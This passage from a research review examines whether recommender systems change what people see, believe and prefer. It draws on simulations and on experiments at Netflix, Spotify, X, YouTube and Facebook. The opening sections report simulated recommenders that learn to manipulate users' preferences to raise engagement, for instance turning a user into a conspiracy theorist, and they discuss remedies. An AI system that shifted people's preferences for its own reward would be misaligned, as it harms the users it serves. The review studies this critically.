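The system can still respond to changes it did not try to cause. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the shortest path, which runs beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent trained with their method takes the long way round, but if the person has fallen in by accident, it takes the short path.

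Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. It slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. It did not stop the drift, because the simulated users always become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed them. Removing the incentive to change people is enough only if the side effects of ordinary recommendation are harmless. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy moves each recommender to a different group of users at every step so that it cannot benefit from its earlier influence. This had worked in the game but not in the news simulation. Farquhar and colleagues found that it slowed the drift at first but led to more drift in the end.

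Path-specific objectives are also hard to apply outside a simulation. Designers need a diagram of what affects what, a way to observe users' preferences, and an estimate of what would have happened under the default. Experiments alone can provide that estimate only for effects one step ahead, so designers have to make further assumptions to estimate later effects.

The penalty in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper applies to any departure from the safe shifts, so it covers side effects as well as deliberate influence, but it can also discourage changes that users would welcome. If the bread course gave Ana an interest in chemistry that she would not have developed with random slates, the penalty would count against the course. Judging recommendations by a fixed model of her preferences causes a related problem. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that if a user independently becomes interested in politics,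 a system that relies on an outdated model will keep recommending too little political content.

### Which preferences should count

Each of these remedies compares a user's preferences with another set, such as the ones the user began with. Carroll and colleagues asked in 2024 which preferences an AI system should serve when it can influence those preferences. They compared eight answers and found a problem with each.

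| What the system aims for | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the preferences held then | Changing people to make them easier to satisfy can pay |
| Satisfaction by the user's final preferences | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Satisfaction by the user's initial preferences | The system can lock in views that the user would have outgrown |
| Satisfaction by the preferences the user would have had without the system | The system cannot help the user to develop better ones |
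| Satisfaction at each moment, without altering how preferences develop | There may be little the system can do |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Clickbait |
| Satisfaction by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| An outcome that no version of the user thinks worse than having no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Far-sighted recommenders that maximise total engagement come closest to satisfying the preferences people have at each moment. This aim seems respectful, since the person watching a video is the one who experiences it, but it is also why the recommender gained by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

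Serving people's initial preferences does not reliably protect them either. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system starts, a system that serves his initial preferences will act to keep him believing them. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life. A system that served his initial ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one, however unhappy he was.

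Good and bad influence can look the same in the model. Suppose that Ana finds opera dull, but after a few recommendations she comes to love it and is glad that the app kept suggesting it. With suitable numbers, her case has the same structure as Bob's: an initial loss of reward, a change in preferences, and high reward afterwards. Most people would approve of Ana's change and object to Bob's because of facts that are not in the model, such as whether the content is true and whether the person had a fair chance to think about it. People also have preferences about how they change, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express these only indirectly.

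They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory that settles such questions. Some cases are also easier than others. If a user would object to a change both before and after it happens, designing a recommender to cause it is hard to justify.

### What the simulations assume about people

The main objection to this research is that the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. Kasirzadeh and Evans's users become more partisan when they see opposing posts, so a recommender that looks far enough ahead will show them these posts. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which manipulation would benefit the recommender, and they say that not every real setting will have this property. Jiang and colleagues model a user who never tires of a favourite item. These simulations therefore assume premises 2 and 3 of Russell's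 argument, so their results cannot be evidence for those premises.

The simulations also make conflicting assumptions about how people respond to posts. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender makes a left-wing user more partisan by showing them right-wing posts. In the news simulation that Krueger and colleagues built and Farquhar and colleagues reused, people become more interested in whatever they see, so a recommender would do this by showing left-wing posts. Real people may respond in either way, or hardly at all, depending on the person and the post. A recommender trained on real behaviour would have to find a pattern that is consistent and strong enough to detect among the other reasons people click.

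The recommender would also need to optimize over a long enough period. If political opinions take months to change, a system that optimizes over only hours, as YouTube's REINFORCE recommender did, gets almost no credit for changing them. It could still learn to exploit moods and interests that change within an evening.

Despite this objection, the simulations show that standard algorithms can exploit people's responses without being instructed to. They also let researchers test remedies against known preferences, which nobody can do with real users. But they cannot show how often tampering happens or how much harm it does. Some descriptions of the research overlook this limit. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, wrote that the 2022 study revealed that "certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences", although the recommenders that Carroll and colleagues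 studied existed only in their simulation.

None of the evidence for user tampering described here comes from real users or a deployed platform, and none dates from 2025 or 2026. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice had "yet to be measured". Experiments on shoppers' valuations and a field experiment on X provide evidence about whether recommendations change people, but not about whether a system learned to change them because doing so raised its reward.

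A platform could test this more directly by randomly assigning users to a myopic or a far-sighted recommender with the same reward, and surveying both groups before the experiment and some months later. It could also show everyone the same slates at the end, because a difference in clicks might otherwise only reflect what each group was being shown. If the far-sighted recommender had moved users further towards preferences that brought it more engagement, that would be evidence of tampering. The evidence would not be conclusive, because the far-sighted recommender might also change people more as a side effect of showing them different things.

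## Effects on what people see and choose

A recommender's effect is the difference between what people do when they use it and what they would do with something else in its place. Researchers therefore have to choose a baseline, such as a list of the most popular items, a chronological feed, random recommendations or whatever users would find by searching. The choice of baseline can change the size and even the direction of the effect.

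Suppose Ana's evening would go like this with four versions of her app:

| What the app offers | Videos Ana watches | Share about baking |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised recommendations | 10 | 60% |
| The most popular videos | 7 | 14% |
| A chronological feed | 8 | 63% |
| A search box only | 4 | 100% |

The personalised recommendations narrow Ana's viewing to her favourite subject compared with the popular list, broaden it compared with the search box, and hardly change the mix compared with the chronological feed. None of these baselines shows what Ana would watch if recommenders had never existed. Recommendations to other people helped to make the popular videos popular, and the app may have suggested some of the channels she follows.

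The algorithm under study can also change during an experiment. Around the 2020 US presidential election, researchers compared Facebook's usual feed with a chronological one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to reduce misinformation about voter fraud. The results on exposure to misinformation may therefore partly reflect the emergency algorithm rather than the usual one.

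### How much recommendations add to viewing

Netflix cannot measure the effect of its recommendations by counting how often people watch recommended titles, because it recommends titles that people were likely to watch anyway. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, tried to separate the two, using 35 days of viewing by about 2 million US users in early 2025. They extended the multinomial logit, the standard model of choice. Each day a user picks one of about 7,000 titles or watches nothing, and the appeal of a title is

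appeal = user's vector · title's vector + recommendation bonus + random term

The user's vector depends on what they have watched so far. The bonus depends on the title and on how prominently the home page displays it. Netflix's system varies some recommendations at random in order to learn, so similar users see different titles. The model estimates the bonus from the resulting differences in viewing.

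Zielnicki and colleagues simulated replacing Netflix's recommender with simpler ones. Engagement, which here means the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, fell by 16% with random recommendations and by 12% when everyone saw the most popular titles. It fell by only 4% with matrix factorisation, the kind of method Netflix used a decade earlier. The older method therefore achieved about two-thirds of the current recommender's gain over a popularity list. The true share may be higher, because the researchers did not tune their version of the older method.

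They also asked why users watch a recommended title more often than other people watch it without a recommendation. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an average user has a 0.1% chance of watching a certain film on a given day, or 0.3% if Netflix recommends it. The users whom Netflix actually picks for the film have a 1.6% chance without the recommendation and 3.0% with it. The gap between 3.0% and 0.1% is 2.9 percentage points, which has three parts:

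- Selection contributes 1.5 points, because the chosen users already liked that kind of film.
- Exposure contributes 0.2 points, the gain from recommending the film to an average user.
- Targeting contributes 1.2 points, because the recommendation has a larger effect on the chosen users.

The proportions are close to the study's estimates of 51% for selection, 7% for exposure and 42% for targeting. So about half of the gap would exist without any recommendation. Moderately popular titles gained most from targeting. The biggest hits appeal to nearly everyone, and the most obscure titles may be too niche to target well.

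To check the model, Netflix ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer from the others. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. This is good evidence that the model can predict the effects of modest changes to the home page, but replacing the whole recommender is a much larger change. Users might lose trust in the recommendations, which would make the losses larger than predicted, or they might search more and consult friends, which would make them smaller. The model also gives each title the same bonus for all users, although some people probably follow suggestions more readily than others.

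These are estimates of what the recommender is worth to Netflix. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about the benefit to users. Five of the six authors worked for Netflix and have a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor. Their model treats everything else a person might do that day, apart from watching Netflix, as a single option, so an extra evening of viewing counts the same whether it replaced boredom or sleep.

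### Attention and expectations

A recommendation can lead someone to watch a film by bringing it to their attention or by changing how good they expect it to be. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) used MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not stream them, to try to distinguish these effects. For each of 1,006 users, they ranked the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided the list into consecutive sets of three. They randomly assigned one film from each set to the control group, one to the exposure group and one to the recommendation group.

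The site kept the control films out of its "top picks". Films in the exposure group could appear in a survey that showed the title and poster and asked users how much they expected to like the film. Films in the recommendation group could appear both in the survey and among the top picks, which also showed the site's predicted rating.

Over six months, users watched 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the exposure films and 3.2% of the recommended ones. These figures cover only trios with at least one film featured in the survey or the top picks. Drawing attention to a film added 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it added another 1.8. The two effects were 1.1 and 1.3 points on a looser measure of viewing based on ratings alone. The total effect is similar on both measures, at 2.0 and 2.4 points, so it is more certain than the split between attention and recommendation.

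The evidence that recommendations changed expectations is weaker. On average, recommendations had no significant effect on how much users expected to like a film or how sure they were. Effects appeared only where users had been unsure beforehand. For the most uncertain users, the estimates imply that a recommendation moved the expected rating about 0.06 stars closer to the site's prediction. This seems too little to explain why viewing more than doubled. But the researchers could measure later expectations only for films that people had not yet watched, so they missed users whom a recommendation had convinced to watch.

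Recommendations also led people to look for more information, raising the chance that a user opened a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points from a baseline of 1.2%. The survey had no such effect. Another part of the gain may come from repetition, since a user could see a top pick on the home page repeatedly but saw a film in the survey only once or twice. The participants were also unusually keen on films. All had rated more than 100, and only about a third of those invited enrolled.

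### Displayed ratings as anchors

Some sites display a predicted rating next to each item. This rating can act as an anchor, a number that pulls people's later judgements towards it. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) tested this in three laboratory experiments in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*

In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Some first saw a message predicting they would give it 4.5 stars, and others saw a prediction of 1.5 stars. The researchers had made up both numbers. People shown the high prediction gave the episode 3.48 stars on average, those shown the low one gave it 2.78, and those shown no prediction gave it 3.22. When the message said the system was in early development, the difference between the high and low groups shrank to 0.25 stars and was no longer statistically significant. People therefore took some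 account of how reliable the prediction seemed.

The second experiment used a working recommender. The researchers raised some of its predictions by 1.5 stars and lowered others by 1.5. Ratings were about half a star higher after raised predictions than after lowered ones, but unaltered predictions had no detectable effect. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each star added to a prediction raised their ratings by about 0.35 stars.

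It is less clear whether the predictions changed people's enjoyment. In the sitcom experiment, a prediction shown only after the episode had a similar effect to one shown before it, with gaps of 0.55 and 0.70 stars respectively. A prediction shown afterwards cannot have changed what the episode was like to watch, so it presumably affected how people turned their experience into a rating. The experiments also asked for ratings straight away, so they did not test for lasting changes in people's taste in sitcoms or jokes.

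A change in what people would pay is harder to dismiss as a change in how they use a rating scale. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* describes follow-up experiments in which people said what they would pay for digital songs after seeing recommendations that the researchers had assigned at random or deliberately distorted. The recommendations affected the amounts people named, even when they had to listen to a sample first. The Carlson School of Management puts the effect at 10% to 15% for each extra star, so someone who would pay $1.00 for a song shown with three stars would pay $1.10 to $1.15 for the same song shown with four.

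Anchoring can also corrupt the data a recommender learns from. Suppose Ana would give a film three stars if she saw no prediction, but the system predicts four. If her rating moves by 0.35 stars, as in the joke experiment, she gives it 3.35. The system's measured error is then 0.65 stars instead of 1, and its training data contain a higher rating than she would have given unprompted.

These results apply mainly to sites that display ratings. *Understanding effects of personalized vs aggregate ratings* (2016) reports that an average of other people's ratings has a similar effect to a personalised prediction, and suggests that a plain list of top items may reduce or remove the bias. If a social media feed orders posts by a hidden score, users can't anchor on that score. The feed has to influence them through what it shows, though a count of likes beside a post could still act as an anchor.

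### Variety for one person and for everyone

A recommender can make each person's choices more varied while making different people's choices more alike. Suppose one person watches only bread videos, another only football, a third only chess and a fourth only gardening. If a recommender leads all four to split their time equally between bread and football, each person watches two subjects instead of one, but everyone watches the same two, and the group now covers two subjects instead of four. The reverse can also happen, if four people who all watch bread and football each switch to a different single subject.

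Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found the reverse pattern on Spotify. For two weeks in 2019, 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service saw a shelf of ten podcasts. For some users, a model chose the podcasts based on their music listening and demographic details. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country. Personalisation raised the number of podcasts streamed by 29%, from about 0.08 to 0.10 per user, mainly because more people tried one.

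To measure variety for each listener, Holtz and colleagues used Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ s ln s

The entropy of a person's listening is −Σ s ln s, where s is the share in each category. It is 0 for someone who listens only to news, 0.33 for a 90–10 split between news and comedy, and 0.69 for an even split. Among people who listened to at least one podcast, personalised recommendations lowered average entropy by 11.5%, meaning that individuals' listening was narrower on average. They also increased the differences between listeners, which were measured separately, by 6%.

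Personalisation also changed who became a listener, which complicates the comparison of listeners. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have tried a podcast either way, and still found a fall in variety. Listening from other parts of the app also became about 3% less varied, and they suggest that recommendations may affect what people seek out for themselves. A simpler explanation is that some users discovered a podcast on the shelf and later returned to it through search or their library.

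A 2019 field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar had different results. According to Holtz and colleagues, it found that introducing recommendations left variety for each individual unchanged or increased it, but reduced the variety of sales overall. Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in setting, algorithm and measurement, with the earlier study looking at sales of particular products and theirs at categories.

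The baseline may matter just as much. Lee and Hosanagar studied the introduction of recommendations, while Spotify compared personalised recommendations with popular ones. A popular list shows many people the same ten podcasts, so personalisation is almost certain to make their listening less alike by comparison. Spotify also kept its recommendations fixed for the two weeks, so its experiment could not detect the effect in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, where choices became more alike because the system kept retraining on its own results.

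The Netflix study compared several baselines using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration that sums the squares of each title's share of viewing. Four titles with equal shares have an HHI of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and two have an HHI of 0.5. In the simulations, switching from Netflix's current recommender to a popularity list raised the HHI by 42.5%, equivalent to a 30% fall in the number of equally popular titles. Switching to matrix factorisation raised it by 37.5%, but switching to random recommendations lowered it by only 2.5%. Even with random recommendations, people in the model mostly chose titles that suited their tastes, and many liked the same titles.

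Netflix's recommender spreads viewing much more widely than a popularity list does, and slightly less widely than random selection would. This comparison covers the whole catalogue, so it does not show whether each member watches a wider range of titles.

### Whose posts reach people on Twitter

On social media, recommenders affect whose posts people see. If a politician's posts reach 12% of users with an algorithmic feed and 8% of similar users with a chronological one, the algorithm has increased the politician's reach by half. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues at Twitter, working with academics, made this kind of comparison in a randomised experiment on about 2 million users, published in 2022. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025), the experiment found that the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning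 ones, but found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups.

The random assignment makes this strong evidence that the algorithm changed what people saw, but it does not show why. An algorithm that predicts engagement could favour one side because that side's politicians write posts that draw more replies, even if it uses no information about their politics.

To examine the reasons, Efstratiou and colleagues used the feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Most participants leaned left, so the researchers matched each of the 188 right-leaning participants with a similar left-leaning one. They compared which accounts appeared in these 376 people's algorithmic and chronological feeds.

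The algorithm showed people posts from fewer accounts, an average of about 47 per person compared with about 85 in the chronological feed. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 people and the algorithmic feeds of 179, nearly half the group. The *New York Times*, the Associated Press and CNN were among the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feeds, but several right-wing commentators took their place in the algorithmic ones.

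Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from the algorithm than left-leaning ones in the feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. Accounts also tended to gain visibility if they posted more agitating material or if Musk replied to or retweeted them. They tended to lose visibility if they posted more about politics or had been verified under Twitter's old system, as many businesses and government officials had. Paying for verification made no difference. The advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared once the researchers accounted for Musk's attention, verification and posting style.

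Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that these accounts probably gained because of how they behaved and whom Musk noticed, not because of their politics as such. This is plausible, but the statistical adjustment cannot establish it. If Musk replied to certain accounts because he shared their politics, then their politics helped them partly by attracting his attention, and adjusting for that attention would understate the advantage their politics gave them. The explanation also makes little difference to users, who saw more from right-leaning accounts either way.

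Having the same politics made less difference to whether two participants saw the same accounts in their algorithmic feeds than in their chronological ones. The algorithm showed Democrats and Republicans more of the same accounts, including Musk's, so a feed can favour one side without separating the two.

Researchers can audit a feed without recruiting volunteers by using automated accounts. Efstratiou and colleagues describe an audit by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, who ran 120 such accounts on X during the 2024 presidential election. Right-leaning accounts benefited most when the feed showed posts from accounts the user didn't follow. This agrees with the earlier findings, although this method only shows what the algorithm offers particular artificial users.

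### YouTube and the "rabbit hole"

The "rabbit hole" claim is that YouTube's recommendations lead ordinary viewers step by step towards extreme videos. An influential 2020 audit by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues traced recommendations to find routes from milder channels to the alt-right, a far-right movement. Such an audit can show that a route exists, but researchers also need data on viewers to find out how many people take it and whether they would have reached the same videos anyway.

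Automated accounts can help separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's. In a 2024 study, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used pairs of "counterfactual bots". One bot imitates a real user's behaviour, while the other follows recommendations at random. Suppose 20% of the videos the first bot watches are extreme, compared with 12% for the second. The user's own choices then led to more extreme viewing than the recommendations alone would have. If the figures were reversed, the recommendations alone would have led to more extreme viewing than the user's choices did.

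Media Bias Detector's *examining media coverage of misinformation* cites research by Hosseinmardi and Duncan Watts as showing that people watch extreme content mainly because they choose to. It also cites a more recent finding that only 0.4% of recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. Both findings are evidence against the idea that YouTube routinely sends ordinary viewers to extremist channels.

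Individual viewers can differ widely from an average of 0.4%. Suppose 1,000 viewers receive 100 recommendations each, so 400 of the 100,000 recommendations are for extremist videos. If YouTube spread them evenly, fewer than half of the viewers would see one, but if they all went to ten people, those ten would see 40 each on average. The rabbit-hole claim would be much stronger if those ten had watched only mainstream news, because YouTube would be introducing them to something new, than if they already subscribed to extremist channels and were mostly getting more of what they had asked for.

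Subscriptions also make it harder to assign responsibility. A person may subscribe to a channel because a friend mentioned it or because YouTube recommended it a year ago. In the second case, an audit that treats the subscription as the person's own choice will miss the recommender's part in it. Counterfactual bots have a similar limitation if they start from a real user's history, because earlier recommendations may have influenced that history.

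Links from other sites also make it hard to count the views a recommender causes. Suppose a man follows a link from a forum to a conspiracy video and then watches five similar videos that YouTube recommends. Five of his six views came from recommendations, but he might not have watched any of them without the forum link. YouTube did not start his interest, though it may have prolonged it. Whether the five views count as an effect of the recommender depends on the baseline, which could be a YouTube that recommends other videos or one that recommends nothing.

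### What creators learn from ranking

All of these studies compare people who choose from much the same supply of videos, films or posts, but ranking can also change the supply. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that ranking systems reward some messages, so the people who post learn "what travels" and what is available to everyone gradually changes. He calls engagement ranking a "selection environment". On this view, ranking could seriously harm the supply of information even if its effects on individual users are small.

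An experiment that changes individual users' feeds will miss most of this effect. Suppose 20% of a platform's posts would be angry without ranking. Creators discover that anger attracts attention, and the share rises to 30%. The algorithm then ranks the angrier posts higher, so people with the algorithmic feed see 40%. An experiment that switches some users to a chronological feed compares 40% with 30% and finds an effect of 10 percentage points. The full effect of ranking is 20 points, but the experiment misses half of it because the chronological group also sees the extra angry posts that creators make.

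Creators as a group could change because existing creators learn to post differently, or because those who already post angry material gain an audience while others give up. The first change is probably easier to reverse, because creators who have adapted to one set of weights can adapt to another, but those who have left the platform may not come back.

Clementson's article is a commentary with no new data. The political scientist Kevin Munger goes further and argues that feedback from audiences to producers is "by far the largest effect" of social media, but he bases this on his own model of supply and demand. The most direct evidence comes from people who post, such as the Polish party that told Facebook the company's 2018 ranking change had made the party's posts more negative, though this is only one party's account.

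Efstratiou and colleagues found that Twitter accounts that posted more agitating material gained visibility, which is consistent with such an incentive. Twitter later began paying some creators, which gave them another reason to seek attention. But the study's data cover only one month, so they cannot show whether anyone changed what they posted in response.

Other feeds give creators incentives too. A chronological feed rewards frequent posting, and a popularity list favours whatever quickly attracts the most people. Even without ranking, creators would notice which posts people liked.

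## Effects on beliefs, political attitudes and well-being

To test whether a feed changes what people believe, researchers alter the feeds of randomly chosen users for days or months and survey them afterwards. They often measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Respondents rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). If a respondent rates their own party's voters at 75 and the other party's at 35, the gap is 40 degrees.

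### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election campaign, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms, where they saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Yet their affective polarisation, views on issues and political knowledge did not differ significantly from those of people who kept the usual feed. The increase in untrustworthy political content may have offset any calming effect of less incivility.

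In another experiment from the same project, with 23,377 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). Participants saw more content from the other political side and less uncivil language, but there was no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims.

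The chronological-feed study ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so it overlapped with the 63 emergency changes to Facebook's usual feed. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.

Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Suppose the chronological share was 10% and the algorithmic share was 5.9%. If the emergency changes cut the algorithmic share by 24% throughout the study, that share would have been 7.8% without them, and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%. This estimate is rough because the changes covered only part of the study period and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. The news also changed after the election, which could have affected what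 people read.

Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but their critics say they did not report the emergency changes. UCD, one critic's university, notes that Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its authors, although according to the study, the company had no right to approve it before publication.

The comparison could also have missed an effect on attitudes if the emergency changes made the usual feed less harmful than it normally is. Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes. They add that platforms do not register changes to their algorithms in advance, as researchers do with their study plans, so a company could improve its algorithm when it knows researchers are watching.

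### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The chronological-feed study tested the effects of removing an algorithmic feed, but not of introducing one. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) could test both changes without the company's cooperation.

Of the 4,965 US users who completed the study, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They compared users who had to switch feeds with users who started on the same feed and stayed on it. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

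| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news questions combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
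| Low well-being | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Only the first five effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the original group to a position more conservative than about 55% of it. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, though the sample was too small to compare political groups reliably.

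The positive result comes from the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed. The 95% confidence interval for the combined index runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be anywhere from a third of the estimate to nearly twice the estimate. The null result for switching the algorithm off is more precise because it comes from a larger group of 3,759 people. The reported p-value implies an interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 for that group. If switching off had reversed a shift of 0.12, the study would very probably have detected it.

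In the follow-up survey, 85% of participants said they had stayed on their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who installed a browser extension that recorded their settings, 89% were on their assigned feed, but people willing to install an extension may also be more conscientious. The main estimates include everyone who finished the study, whether or not they complied, which would normally make an effect look smaller. Gauthier and colleagues got very similar results when they estimated the effect on compliers alone.

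### Follows that outlast the algorithm

To explain why only one of the switches had an effect, Gauthier and colleagues examined what the algorithm showed people and which accounts they then followed. The extension recorded the first 100 posts in both versions of each person's feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic version, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, while posts from news organisations were 58% less common.

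People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but not liberal ones. Users who followed the conservative activists would keep seeing their posts after returning to the chronological feed. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, then follows five activists that the algorithm shows them, who each post ten times a day. The activists would write 50 of the 150 daily posts in that person's chronological feed.

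Gauthier and colleagues found a smaller difference of this kind. After the seven weeks, they checked what participants would see in a chronological feed. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common for those who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had not. This could explain both the null result on Facebook and Instagram and why turning off the algorithm has little effect on long-time users, who already follow the accounts it introduced them to.

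The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence that attitudes changed. Gauthier and colleagues had data on follows for only 556 of the 1,206 users who started on the chronological feed. Of those who switched to the algorithmic feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch, a difference of about ten people. The new follows also may not have changed people's views, since seven weeks of algorithmic posts could have caused both the follows and the change in views. A stronger test would be to switch people to the algorithmic feed, then switch a random half of them back and see whether their views stayed changed.

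Another possibility is that the two starting groups respond differently because they contain different kinds of people. The algorithmic feed was the default, so users of the chronological feed had chosen it. These users were older on average and more likely to have a degree. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still contribute.

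Four academics quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) considered the research rigorous but warned against generalising from it. Celia Díaz Catalán noted that X's algorithm changes constantly, so the results could differ today. Walter Quattrociocchi argued that an algorithm that promotes engaging content might favour a different political side in another country.

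### Moving hostile posts up or down

A switch to a chronological feed changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later version in *Science*, 2025) reports an experiment on X in the summer of 2024 that changed only the position of hostile political posts. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

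The 1,256 participants used X through a browser extension for ten days. The extension left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of one group, which cut its exposure to them by 91%. In a parallel experiment, the extension added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group.

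People shown fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did, and those shown more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Each result was barely statistically significant, with intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17. They are more convincing together because two separate experiments produced effects in opposite directions, as the theory predicted. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few were probably giving answers they thought the researchers wanted.

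The researchers surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so it is unclear how long the change lasted. They admitted only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political or social posts. Someone who mostly follows baking accounts would have far fewer hostile posts to lose. The researchers also asked participants to use X only on the web.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement, but the study was too small to rule one out. For example, people shown fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group. A drop of more than a third would matter to a platform if it were real, but it could easily be chance in a sample of this size.

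### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer and larger test around the 2024 US election. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political groups, picked three entries and added two of their own. The test had 9,386 participants. Over six months, a browser extension altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of some of them, chosen at random. By the final survey in January 2025, these participants had used the altered feeds for about three to four months.

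Two of the algorithms are named for "bridging" posts, which have qualities such as compassion, curiosity and careful reasoning. The table shows effects, in standard deviations, on affective polarisation and on people's reported experiences of the platforms. An asterisk marks effects that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Algorithm | What it did | Polarisation | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
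| Uprank Bridging | Moved bridging posts and comments up | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved insults, threats and moral outrage down | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
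| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable and politically varied news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five combined | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The combined effect on polarisation is small, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to a position less polarised than about 51% of it. On the thermometer, the gap between the parties averaged about 40 degrees and shrank by 1.5. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-run rise in American polarisation of about 0.6 degrees a year, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of change. That comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, since about 96% of the gap remained.

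The evidence for an effect is also fairly weak. The thermometer result alone falls just short of statistical significance, and the combined index reaches it only when it includes questions about having friends in each party. The team tested eight survey outcomes. If the algorithms had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 34%. However, four of the five algorithms were meant to reduce polarisation, and the estimates for all five show a reduction. The differences between the algorithms are too uncertain to tell which worked best.

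Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. Similar proportions of the treated and control groups answered the follow-up surveys, so dropouts probably did not create the difference between the groups. However, people who keep an extension for months may not react to the treatment as other people would.

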